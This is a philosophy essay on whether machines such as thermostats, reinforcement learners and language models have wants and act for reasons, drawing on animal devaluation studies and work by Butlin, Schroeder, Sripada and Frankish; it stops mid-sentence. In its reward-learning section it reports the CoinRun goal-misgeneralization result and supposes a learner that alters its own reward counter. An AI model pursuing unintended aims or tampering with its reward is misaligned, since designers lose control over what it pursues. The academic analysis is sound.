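The meaning of a stored sentence doesn't settle its role either. In *The Fox and the Crow*, a hungry fox has the sentence "I have the cheese". If the fox's program treats the sentence as a question, it checks whether the sentence follows from the fox's beliefs, finds that it doesn't, and stops. If the program treats the sentence as a goal, it has to find a way to make the sentence true, for instance by praising the crow so that it sings and drops the cheese. The direction of fit of the same sentence therefore depends on how the program uses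 it.

Language agents complicate the test because the labels are part of the language model's input. If we replaced "Valentine's Day party" with "G0034", the model could no longer plan the party, so the words do affect what the agent does. But a recipe's words also affect what a cook does, and we don't think of the recipe as the cook's desire. A better test would keep the party and change only the attitude, replacing "You desire that there be a party" with "Somebody has asked you to arrange a party". If the resident behaved in exactly the same way, even when the party became expensive or a neighbour objected to it, then the original sentence would be effective only because the model tends to carry out whatever task is in the file, and not because of the word "desire".

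To count as a goal, a stored state has to persist while it is unsatisfied, help select means as the system's beliefs change, and stop prompting action once the system takes it to be satisfied. This is close to Smith's account of desire, and a difference engine can meet it within a narrow range. But it can still be unclear what the goal is. If someone holds an ice cube against the robot's sensor, the reading falls to 21 and the robot stops, although the room is still hot. A person who wanted a cool room wouldn't be satisfied once she noticed the ice. If the robot had beliefs about its own sensor and discounted readings taken with ice on it, we would have better grounds for saying that its goal was a cool room rather than a low reading.

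### A want or an instruction

Anyone with access to the window robot's settings can change its target from 21 to 26, and editing the file in Smallville can make the party planner hate parties. One might conclude that a goal so easy to overwrite is only an instruction the machine carries out, not something it wants.

But carrying out an instruction usually involves a want as well. An employee whose manager asks her to open a window may do it because she wants to be helpful or to keep her job. On the old account, she would have no reason to obey without a want like this. The simple window robot has no such additional want, only code that reads the target. So if the target isn't a want, the robot doesn't follow it for a reason either. It "carries out" the instruction only in the way a player piano carries out the pattern of holes in a paper roll.

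Being easy to overwrite can't disqualify a want by itself. If the surgeon who changed the woman's taste for warm rooms could have done it in a second, the old taste would still have been hers until then. Resistance to overwriting isn't good evidence of a want either. Rao and Georgeff's blindly committed robot would reject a new desire that conflicted with what it was already doing, but we could make a thermostat resist change by locking its dial. (Whether a goal that comes from someone else gives the machine only derived agency is a separate matter.)

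How easily a goal can be overwritten matters more for what it shows about the rest of the system. The person at the window wants a cool room partly because she works badly in the heat and has a guest to look after. If somebody removed just that want, her other wants and beliefs would probably lead her back to it. Similarly, if a user deletes a BDI robot's intention to open the window, the robot may adopt it again on the next cycle, because the room is still hot and the robot still has the desire for a cool one. But if the user changes that desire, nothing else in the robot will restore it. There may also be nothing else in a person that would restore some of her intrinsic desires, but she has many of them, and the others limit how much a change in one can alter what she does.

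In a language agent, the want and the instruction may be in different places. Suppose a user replaces the party in the file with a funeral, and the resident immediately starts arranging the funeral, as it would have started on anything else. If the system wants anything, it more plausibly wants to do whatever task it has, and the sentence about the party was an instruction, like the manager's request to the employee. If the resident instead pointed out that it had already invited the whole town, and looked for a way to hold both events, the party would be influencing it through more than that one sentence. In either case, the tendency to act on what is in the file isn't written in the file. It comes largely from the language model's training, which may also have given the model preferences that nobody wrote down.

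## Wants acquired by learning from reward

While AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself, a training procedure scored each finished game and adjusted the program so that it won more often. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns what to do from a number that scores its results. If a machine can acquire wants that no engineer wrote down, reinforcement learning is one of the most likely ways. Butlin (2023) says in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that psychologists and neuroscientists who study agency generally think people and other animals learn this way too.

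### How a stored value changes

A reinforcement learner's state is its situation as far as it can detect it. The window robot's state might consist of the temperature, the robot's position and which windows are open. The robot acts and receives a reward, which is a number that can be positive, negative or zero. It then enters a new state, which depends partly on what it did. Its task is to find the way of acting that brings the most reward over time. Researchers call any such system an "agent", but we still have to ask whether it acts with an aim.

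The simplest learners store a value, Q, for each act, which estimates how much reward the act will bring. After each act, the learner moves the stored value part of the way towards the reward it received:

Q becomes Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If α = 0.2 and opening a window has a stored value of 4, a robot that opens one and receives a reward of 9 changes the value to 4 + 0.2 × (9 − 4) = 5.

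This rule doesn't work for acts that pay off only later. Driving to a window cools nothing, so the robot would never learn that driving there was worthwhile. A longer rule solves the problem:

Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the value of performing act a in state s. Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best act in the state that follows, and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. The learner therefore values an act for both its immediate reward and the later rewards it makes possible.

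Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 for pushing a window open and nothing for driving to it. Let γ be 0.9, α be 0.2, and both values start at 0. On the first trip, the value of driving stays at 0 and the value of pushing rises to 2. On the second trip, driving leads to a state in which the best act has a value of 2, so the value of driving rises to 0.2 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.36. After many trips, the value of pushing approaches 10 and the value of driving approaches 9, though the robot never receives a reward for driving.

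Haas makes the same point with coffee in *Reinforcement learning*. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has a high expected value because it leads to the drink. Reward and expected value resemble intrinsic and instrumental desire, respectively, though we have yet to see whether either number is a desire.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a 2015 system that combined the longer rule with a neural network to play Atari video games. The system received only the screen's pixels and changes in the score, and it learned to play at a human level. It had to learn each game separately, and lost the ability to play one when it learned another.

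### Two levers

Reinforcement learners can choose acts in two ways. A model-free learner chooses by the stored values of its acts. A model-based learner has a record of what each act leads to, and uses it to work out which act would lead to the best result. Butlin's example of a model-based learner is the program R-Max. One of its tables records the expected state after each act, and another records the expected reward in each state. R-Max calculates the results of every sequence of acts up to a fixed length and begins the most rewarding one.

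Suppose lever A delivers food worth 10 to the learner and lever B delivers water worth 6. After long training, a model-free learner has stored values of 10 for pressing A and 6 for pressing B. Then the food becomes worthless. With a learning rate of α = 0.2, each press of A now multiplies its stored value by 0.8.

| Press | Stored value of A | Stored value of B | Model-free learner presses | Model-based learner presses |
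|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | A | B |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | A | B |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | A | B |
| 4 | 5.12 | 6 | B | B |

The model-free learner presses A three more times before it switches. With a learning rate of 0.05, it would press A ten more times. It has no record that A delivers food, so a change in the worth of food can affect its choice only through the lower rewards it gets from pressing A. The model-based learner predicts that A will deliver food, which is now worth 0, so it presses B at once.

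The model-based learner can do this only if it has learned that the food is worthless, but it can learn that away from the levers. If it tries some of the food from a bowl in another room, it can change the entry for food in its table and use the new entry when it returns. Eating from the bowl wouldn't help the model-free learner, because it didn't press a lever to get that food. Psychologists used this difference to test rats.

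### Rats and devalued food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then taught some rats to dislike the food they had earned and a control group to dislike the free food. Finally, they gave all the rats an extinction test, in which the rats could press the lever again but pressing delivered nothing.

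The rats that had come to dislike the food from the lever pressed less than the control group. They had never received that food for pressing since coming to dislike it, so they couldn't have learned from experience that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Pressing without result would lower the stored value of pressing equally in both groups. Later tests confirmed that the control group disliked the free food about as much as the other rats disliked the food they had worked for, so illness in general doesn't explain the difference in pressing.

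Adams and Dickinson gave rats an aversion to sugar pellets by pairing the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

The natural explanation is that the rats had represented the lever as a way to get this food, and pressed less because they no longer wanted the food. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* reports that Dickinson later turned this explanation into a definition. He counts an action as goal-directed if it results from two representations that together make it reasonable, one of the action as causing an outcome and one of the outcome's current value. These are close to the belief and the want in the belief-desire model.

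Behaviour that merely looks sensible is much weaker evidence. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming. It pecked at the signal, although this had no effect on the food. The experimenters then made pecking cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, because the signal no longer came before food. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and it went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials. In the wild, approaching signs of food usually works, so the pigeon would have seemed to peck because it wanted food and believed that pecking would get it. Heyes and Dickinson argue that evolution can make behaviour well adapted without the animal reasoning this way, so we have to test animals in conditions where such reasoning would lead them to act differently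 from their evolved behaviour.

Later results were more complicated. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two acts in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Immediately afterwards, they injected some of the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. They injected the others six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second act less often than the others, but the first just as often. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately, and half then tasted the sugar again. Those rats performed the first act less often than the rest.

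The first act seems to have depended on a value that the rats could update only by tasting the sugar again. Until then, they were like a model-based learner with an outdated value in its table. Balleine and colleagues think a simpler, reflex-like process influenced the second act, which came just before the sugar. If so, a rat can work less for food it now dislikes without reasoning from a belief and a want. Other researchers have found an effect on lever pressing without a second taste, so psychologists still dispute when a rat needs one.

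The amount of training also matters. Adams later found that rats that had pressed a lever for much longer kept pressing after the food lost its value. The usual explanation is that pressing had become a habit, which the sight of the lever could trigger regardless of what the rat wanted. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that some other animal studies have found the same effect and others have not. In the 2026 paper *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less for a flavour they had just drunk for 45 minutes, as we would expect if habits take time to form.

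Psychologists have struggled to produce this effect in people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which fifty students pressed keys for points over three days, practising one response four times as much as another. The experimenters then changed the rules so that the students earned more by doing nothing. The students had been responding about 90% of the time, and this fell to 38% for the heavily practised response and 36% for the other. Two further experiments also found no effect of extra practice. This test changes what people should believe about an act, whereas devaluation changes how much they want its result. Neither test has reliably shown that extra practice turns a person's actions into habits.

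Even when someone keeps pressing, it may not be a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that inadequate devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Someone who still rather likes crisps after eating a bag of them has a reason to keep working for more. This is less of a problem with a machine like R-Max, because an experimenter can set the stored worth of an outcome to exactly zero and see what the machine does.

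### Dretske on what learning adds

Fred Dretske thought that only a learned disposition could amount to acting on a thought, even though a built-in one can produce the same movement. Butlin explains Dretske's account with the example of a bird that pecks at various things as it explores and finds that red pellets taste good. Some state of the bird's visual system occurs when a red pellet is in view, and as the bird learns, that state comes to cause pecking and eating.

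Dretske's conditions for an action are as follows.

1. A type of internal state is correlated with some feature of the surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce a type of behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

The bird meets all three conditions. If its visual state had occurred at random, pecking in that state would not have brought it tasty pellets, and the link between the state and pecking would not have formed. So the state causes pecking now partly because of what it indicated while the bird was learning. Dretske held that through this learning the state comes to mean that a red pellet is there, and that this meaning helps explain what the bird does.

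Dretske was trying to explain how the meaning of a belief can affect what we do. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she sings plays no part in that. Beliefs might work the same way, with their physical properties moving our muscles and their meanings having no effect. Dretske's answer is that, through learning, a state comes to affect behaviour because of what it indicates.

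The thermostat's metal strip also indicates temperature, and it closes a switch when it bends. But an engineer connected the strip to the switch because the strip indicates temperature. The connection did not result from anything that happened to this thermostat. Dretske's example of an unlearned response was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must track the season and cause the change, but no individual plant learns to do this.

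Daniel Dennett objected that Dretske gave no clear reason why learning should matter so much more than evolution or design. Natural selection also preserves states because of what they indicate, though over generations. One reply is that thermostats and plants would count as agents without the learning condition, but Butlin finds this unsatisfying. A better answer is that learning makes an individual more autonomous, because it then depends less on the information that went into making it. But autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree, so it seems to justify a gradual difference between learned and built-in behaviour rather than the sharp one Dretske wanted.

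Copying raises another difficulty. If a robot learns to open windows and an engineer copies its program into a second robot, the second will open them just as well, although it has learned nothing itself. We can say its dispositions still come from learning, but then the learning doesn't have to be the individual's own.

Engineers can make a system that then learns, so it is hard to accept Dretske's 1993 claim that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because a thing cannot be both artificial and the product of learning. An artificial system that learns could meet Dretske's own conditions for performing actions.

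### Butlin on agents and reasons

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into a thousand categories. During training, it gave an answer for each picture, and the training procedure then used the correct label to adjust the network. This is called supervised learning. Some pattern inside AlexNet came to be correlated with pictures of pandas, and training preserved the link from that pattern to the answer "panda" because of the correlation. So AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

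According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour. Its answers had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to give one answer to make a better one possible later. A reinforcement learner can learn to give up a small reward now to reach a state with larger rewards. Butlin therefore proposes that an agent must produce some of its behaviour through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. This means information about how acts affect later situations must influence the process, and its function must be to promote reward over a whole period of interaction.

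Both kinds of reinforcement learner can meet this standard. The longer update rule passes credit backwards from a reward to the acts that led to it, whereas R-Max works forwards from an act to its results. A robot programmed to follow the best route through a maze fails because it hasn't learned the route. The learner at the two levers would usually fail too, because its situation is the same after every press and it only has to discover which lever gives the most reward. It could qualify if lever A were at the end of a corridor and it had to discover that walking there made food available.

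Butlin's standard applies to a system's history as well as how it works now. Engineers often stop a system's learning once it performs well enough, and Butlin holds that it remains an agent, because earlier learning still explains what it does. Suppose engineers use supervised learning to train a second system to copy the first, by showing it which act the first performs in each state. The copy behaves the same way, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training was not sensitive to the results of its acts. Interpretationists, who judge a system by how best to explain its behaviour, will find this hard to accept.

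A system's history of learning or selection matters to Butlin because it can supply a standard of success. Many philosophers of biology think that a heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so. A heart can pump well or badly, but it isn't an agent. Butlin suggests that the right kind of learning or selection can give a goal to a whole system, whereas other kinds give only a function to a part.

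In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin adds that when reinforcement learners search ahead with a model, they can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The lever case makes this plausible. The model-based learner represents lever B as leading to water and assigns worth to water, so it presses B. If the worth of water changes, or B starts delivering something else, its choice changes accordingly. The model-free learner has only a number attached to pressing B, and the number doesn't record why pressing B is worthwhile.

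On the belief-desire model, this is a good case that the model-based learner acts for reasons. It may not satisfy Quinn, who would ask whether an entry of 6 in a table makes water any more attractive to the machine than a switched-on radio was to the radio man. The learner also can't ask itself whether something is really a reason, as O'Brien's child could. So Butlin's conclusion is most convincing if acting for a reason requires only that a suitable want and belief produce the act in the right way.

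Some philosophers think agency requires looking ahead. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model what one's possible actions would lead to as the essential property of an agent. On that view, a simple model-free learner isn't an agent. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that model-free learners do have a kind of intentionality. They compare model-free learning to fast, unreflective human thinking, and model-based learning to slow reasoning.

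The label engineers give a large network may also be a poor guide to what it has learned. In the online discussion *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, one commenter points out that game-playing systems such as AlphaStar count as model-free but still seem fairly goal-directed. "Model-free" means only that the engineers did not give the system a separate model to search, so the network may still have learned to predict the results of its actions.

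Searching ahead may also change how we think about intention. On Bratman's account, we form an intention and then work out how to carry it out. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that a model-based learner chooses its means and ends together, because it values an act by simulating the whole sequence of steps that might follow. Bratman could reply that people still have to stick to a choice while carrying it out, and that simulating possible futures does not by itself make them do so.

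### Desire as what drives learning

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argued that wanting has three familiar aspects (action, pleasure and reward) and that reward is the essential one. To want something for its own sake is to use one's capacity to represent it in a way that makes it a reward. Roughly, when a person who wants her team to win sees that it has won, her representation of the win contributes to a signal that changes her dispositions. A strong desire contributes to a strong signal. If she fears something, her representation of it works as a punishment.

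Tan (2019), in *Can Machines Have Desires?*, defends this theory with cases where reward occurs without action or without pleasure. Strawson's Weather Watchers seem to find sunshine rewarding, although they can't act. Heroin addicts in one study pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to earn a dose of morphine so small that they gave it no value and felt no pleasure from it. They would not do this for salt water. In another study, electrical stimulation of the brain made rats eat without any of the usual signs of enjoying their food.

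Tan argues that only the learning signal remains. In mammals, cells that release the chemical dopamine seem to provide it. When experimenters played rats a tone and then stimulated the areas that release dopamine, the rats' hearing areas changed to respond better to that tone. This change did not occur when they blocked the dopamine receptors there.

This evidence shows that a learning signal differs from pleasure, but it doesn't establish that wanting consists in having that signal. The addicts were also disposed to work for the drug, which a disposition theory would count as wanting it. We can also imagine Weather Watchers who long for sunshine all their lives but never learn anything from it, and they would seem to want sunshine without any learning signal. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, who defended the theory with him, compare the theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. They could reply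 that the imagined Watchers have only something that resembles desire, as another clear liquid may resemble water.

The theory can apply to machines, because a program can have a learning signal without feelings or a body. Tan discusses actor-critic programs, in which one part, the actor, chooses what to do and another part, the critic, estimates how well things are going and sends the actor a correction. Tan argues that such a program can represent things as rewards, so it can plausibly have desires. Some of these programs are very simple, which many people will take as a reason to reject the theory.

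Under Schroeder's definition, though, the program must represent something as a reward. An error signal alone isn't enough, because then AlexNet would want pandas whenever somebody corrected it. The model-free lever learner isn't a clear case either, because it receives a number after each press but has no representation of food. A program that recognised food with a camera and computed its reward from what it recognised would fit the definition much better.

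Schroeder's theory covers only intrinsic desires, while Haas proposes an alternative that also covers instrumental ones. On Haas's theory, an organism desires something if, below the level of conscious thought, it attributes reward or expected value to it. The two theories disagree about the model-free learner just after the food loses its worth. On Schroeder's theory, the learner no longer wants food, if it ever did, but keeps pressing A. Haas's theory implies that it still wants to press A, because it still attributes a high expected value to pressing it, even though what it would get is now worth nothing to it. Something similar may happen when people keep doing things they no longer see any point in.

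Haas thinks these ideas help explain human action generally. Since the 1990s, researchers have found that dopamine cells fire in a pattern that closely matches the correction in the longer update rule, r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). The cells respond when things go better or worse than expected. Reward also influences what people look at and attend to. If experimenters show a face to one eye and a house to the other, people see the two alternate and are more likely to see whichever one the experimenters have rewarded. Haas suggests we might eventually replace the everyday idea of desire with reward and expected value, which could help explain weakness of will and addiction.

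Peter Railton argued in 2017 that evaluation of this kind is central to our ability to act for reasons. He thinks that our emotional system learns what is worth doing, builds a model of our situation and guides us through it, often before we consciously deliberate. A woman who feels uneasy at a friend's silence, and softens what she was about to say, may be responding to a good reason that she never puts into words. If Railton is right, we can act for a reason without separately reflecting on it. A machine that learned to evaluate its situation would then have part of what matters in human action. But Railton is describing creatures with feelings, so his view leaves open whether a machine could do the same without them.

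### What a reward learner wants

A reward may shape a system without being what the system seeks. In the textbook that Haas quotes, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto suggest that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of reward, but it doesn't follow that every reinforcement learner wants reward. The update rules use the reward as a number to change the stored values, and a model-free learner doesn't have to represent that number as something to obtain. Similarly, evolution favoured rats whose ancestors left many descendants, but a rat that presses a lever for sugar is not trying to have descendants. When engineers stop training a system, rewards no longer change it, and it goes on behaving as it learned to.

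So training a system with reward does not show that it wants reward. A trained system may still want things, and reward could be one of them. A model-based learner that represented its own reward counter and valued a higher count, for example, might try to change the counter directly. On Schroeder's theory, a creature wants the things it represents as rewards, such as sugar, and not the learning signal, so the theory does not imply that a system that learns from reward wants reward itself. But the theory has trouble with a system that has stopped learning. If the system no longer produces any learning signal, the theory seems to imply that it has lost its desires, even though it still pursues the same things in the same way.

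A system may also learn an aim that differs from the one its designers rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a system to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the system often ran past it to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles skilfully, so it hadn't forgotten how to play. During training, running to the right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward, so the rewards hadn't favoured either aim.

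This doesn't prove that the system wanted to reach the end of the level, since it may have had only a habit of moving right and skill at avoiding obstacles. To decide, we would have to change the situation and see how it adapted, as psychologists did with the rats. For instance, we could put the end of the level on the left and see whether the system turned round. We could also look inside the system. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. The researchers found eleven channels, each a grid of numbers, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing these numbers, they could partly control where the network's mouse went without moving the cheese. These channels look much more like part of a goal than a habit of moving in one direction would. But they could also be part of a belief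 about where the cheese is, since changing that belief would also change where the mouse went. The researchers also found that the network had several goals, which depended on its situation.

Whether the CoinRun system made a mistake depends on where we think its aim comes from. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada says that the reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, establishes what matters to the learner. On that view, the system wanted the coin all along and was wrong about how to get it. If instead its aim is whatever its learned states lead it to pursue, it may have got what it wanted, even though its designers wanted something else. The second view seems better if the system didn't represent the coin as worth getting, because then nothing in it would count as an unsatisfied want for the coin.

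Sripada's main argument is that no reinforcement learner is truly morally responsible for what it does, because a designer or biology fixes its reward function in advance. Learning can't change the reward function, because the agent learns by using it as the measure of success. If the function favours cheese over grapes, the agent can choose grapes by accident or through ignorance, but not knowingly and competently. An agent with a bad reward function is stuck with bad aims in the same way. Letting the agent learn its reward function wouldn't help, because it would need some higher measure of success to learn by, and that measure would also be fixed in advance.

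The argument assumes that a well-informed learner always follows its reward function, which the CoinRun result gives us some reason to doubt. Even if we accept the argument, it is about responsibility and doesn't show that the learner has no wants. An agent that always chooses cheese when it knows what it is doing is a good candidate for wanting cheese. The argument does cast doubt on whether the learner has the stronger kind of ownership, in which an agent can examine a want and keep or drop it. A reinforcement learner may revise its opinion of a lever, but it could not use the same process to revise what the reward function favours.

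Sripada accepts that the argument would apply equally to people if they are reinforcement learners, which he regards as an open empirical question. This is a new form of the parity reply. Haas notes one difference: nobody gives an animal points, so its brain has to treat the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace as a reward. People may also set goals, such as getting married, and then find progress towards them rewarding.

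A fixed starting point can still lead to wants that nobody chose in advance. In Sripada's example, a boy who innately likes company and displays of athletic skill watches football with his father and friends, and comes to care about the Detroit Lions. He acquired his want for the Lions to win through his own experience rather than from evolution. A reinforcement learner whose rewards could attach to new things in this way might acquire wants of its own that its designers never considered.

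## Wants and reasons in large language models

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose an engineer connects one to the window robot, sends it the temperature as text, and lets it move the arm by writing commands. When the room gets hot, the model writes that it would like to cool the room for the guests, then writes the command that opens the window. Unlike the thermostat, this machine produces text expressing a want and a reason, so we have to ask whether it has that want and whether it acted for that reason.

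### How training produces a chatbot

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes two main phases of training. In the first, the training procedure gives the model the beginning of an existing text, such as "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", and adjusts the network so that it assigns a higher probability to the next word, "way". After a vast number of these adjustments, the model continues text very well, but it isn't much use in conversation. In the second phase, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Developers also reward models for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

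The difference between these phases matters on Butlin's account of agency. In the first phase, the model predicts text that someone else has already written, so its predictions don't affect what comes next, just as AlexNet's labels don't affect which picture it sees next. When training rewards a model for completing a task, the model writes every step itself, and an early step can make later success possible. A model that learned to run the tests before changing any code, because this led to more reward later, would have learned something about instrumental value.

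Neither phase of training settles whether the model wants anything. Keeping track of what people want helps to predict what they write, but a historian can keep track of Napoleon's aims without sharing them. Reward can produce a habit as well as a want, as the CoinRun experiment showed. More facts about training may not settle the matter. Some people credit these models with humanlike abilities, while others see only shallow pattern matching. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

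### Representing a goal and having one

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have inner representations of the world and whether they have settled dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the model's internal activity contained information about the board.

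A representation of a board is more like a belief than a want, though, and even a representation of an aim isn't necessarily a want. In tests on six models from four families, *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that the models represented what the sender of a message was trying to accomplish more reliably than they acted on it. A model might represent that a user is looking for comfort and still answer only the literal question. If we find a state inside a model that represents a comforted user, we still have to find out whether it works as a belief about the user or as one of the model's own goals.

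The evidence about dispositions to act is less clear. Producing text doesn't prevent a model from acting, since people do a great deal by writing, and some models also control robotic arms. Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous proposals if it had previously played the other role. Coding agents now go much further, dividing an objective into subgoals, testing their work, and changing the plan when a test fails. Stalnaker's theory of desire fits this behaviour well.

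But the user supplies a coding agent's objective, and the agent often begins a session with no memory of the last. A slight change in the wording of a question can also produce a very different response, which makes it hard to see all the responses as means to one end. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

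Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess today and another wants to write a poem tomorrow. This would satisfy the wanting condition, which doesn't require wants to last. Alternatively, one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied responses. This second reply is harder to test, because almost any response could count as an attempt to please somebody. We would need cases in which pleasing the user and some other aim led to different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

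In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals to language model agents. They propose combining behavioural tests with an examination of a model's internal representations, and try this on a model that has to cross a grid to reach a goal. The combination makes sense because each kind of evidence is weak alone. The model could move towards the goal by following a fixed rule, and a representation of the goal might have no influence on where the model goes.

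### Whether wants explain what a chatbot does

An interpretationist can judge whether a model has wants by asking how well wants explain what it does, without looking inside it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, propose three criteria for a good explanation. It should make accurate predictions, apply to many circumstances that we can specify independently, and be easy to use. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use, but we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" is a better explanation because it also lets us predict that she won't want more after several cups.

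If we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask for facts about Lu, it may write that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle explain this from the model's training and its billions of internal numbers, but nobody could use such an explanation in conversation. Saying that the model believes Lu is a professor is much easier. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that interpretationists have some reason to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to language models, and stress that on this view a model could have them without being conscious. Their best examples are of beliefs, however, so a critic can accept those examples and still ask what the model wants.

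Their other argument concerns new names. Some researchers compare language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without wanting or intending anything. A photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare because the original did. But a model can draw a diagram and make up a name for one of its parts. The name can't inherit its reference from the training text, because nobody who wrote that text used it for that part. According to a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to use it for something. So if the new name refers to part of the diagram, the model seems to have had an intention.

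Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reason in the opposite direction. They hold that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, so what the models write has no meaning. Which argument we prefer depends on whether we are more confident that the new name refers to something or that the model intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a compromise: most of what a model writes has meaning in the way a photocopy does, but the names it invents don't refer to anything.

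Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) takes an interpretationist approach to what chatbots want, if they want anything. A natural candidate is a desire to be helpful, harmless and honest, since developers train chatbots to behave that way and we can often predict their responses by assuming they have this desire.

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) attributes much less to these models. He asked ChatGPT questions about the novelist Balzac, including where a fan should go to see the town where Balzac married. ChatGPT's answers made sense if it believed that Balzac married in Berdychiv, and Frankish thinks we could attribute millions of other beliefs to it on similar grounds. But he sees no reason to say that it wants to inform or advise anyone. In his view, someone interpreting a system should attribute to it the desires it ought to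 have given its needs, and a chatbot has no needs that communication would meet.

A chess computer makes good moves without enjoying the game, so the only desire we have to attribute to it is to play chess. Frankish thinks a chatbot likewise has one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must respond cooperatively, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules for one session by asking for fiction or verse.

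Frankish answers the objection that people are only playing the chat game too by saying that their words are part of a much wider pattern of behaviour, which we can't predict without attributing many more desires. This is a good reply, but it makes his conclusion depend on the limits of the systems he was writing about, which only exchanged text. An agent that edits files, runs programs and looks for another method when one fails also has behaviour beyond conversation, and a desire to get the program working seems to explain that behaviour better than a desire to play the chat game.

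### Wants that belong to a character

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. If we ask it to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it will say that it has done so, and at the end it will name an object that fits all its answers. But if we rerun the last step, it may name a different object that also fits. The chatbot apparently never settled on an object, although the character it was playing claimed to have one in mind.

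On this reading, when the model at the window writes that it wants to cool the room, the character wants this and the model doesn't, just as Hamlet wants revenge and the actor doesn't. This helps explain why wording matters so much, since a small change in the prompt may call for a different character. But an actor also has wants, such as wanting to perform well. If the model is like an actor in this way, it has at least one want, perhaps Frankish's desire to play the game. If it has no wants of its own, there is no performer whose wants differ from the character's, and the comparison with Hamlet is much weaker.

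The distinction between model and character also becomes less clear if training makes one character very stable. Suppose the model at the window plays someone who looks after the guests, whatever the prompt. It opens windows, checks for smoke, and tries the fan when the latch sticks. Even if we still said that only the character cares about the guests, the states that guide the character's behaviour would also guide everything the robot did, which is all the disposition theory requires. Present models are not this stable, so role-play remains a reasonable account of many things they say about themselves.

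### Experiments on preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' choices are consistent in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving an endangered animal, and fitted a utility function to the answers. The function treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average, so it predicts how often the model will make each choice:

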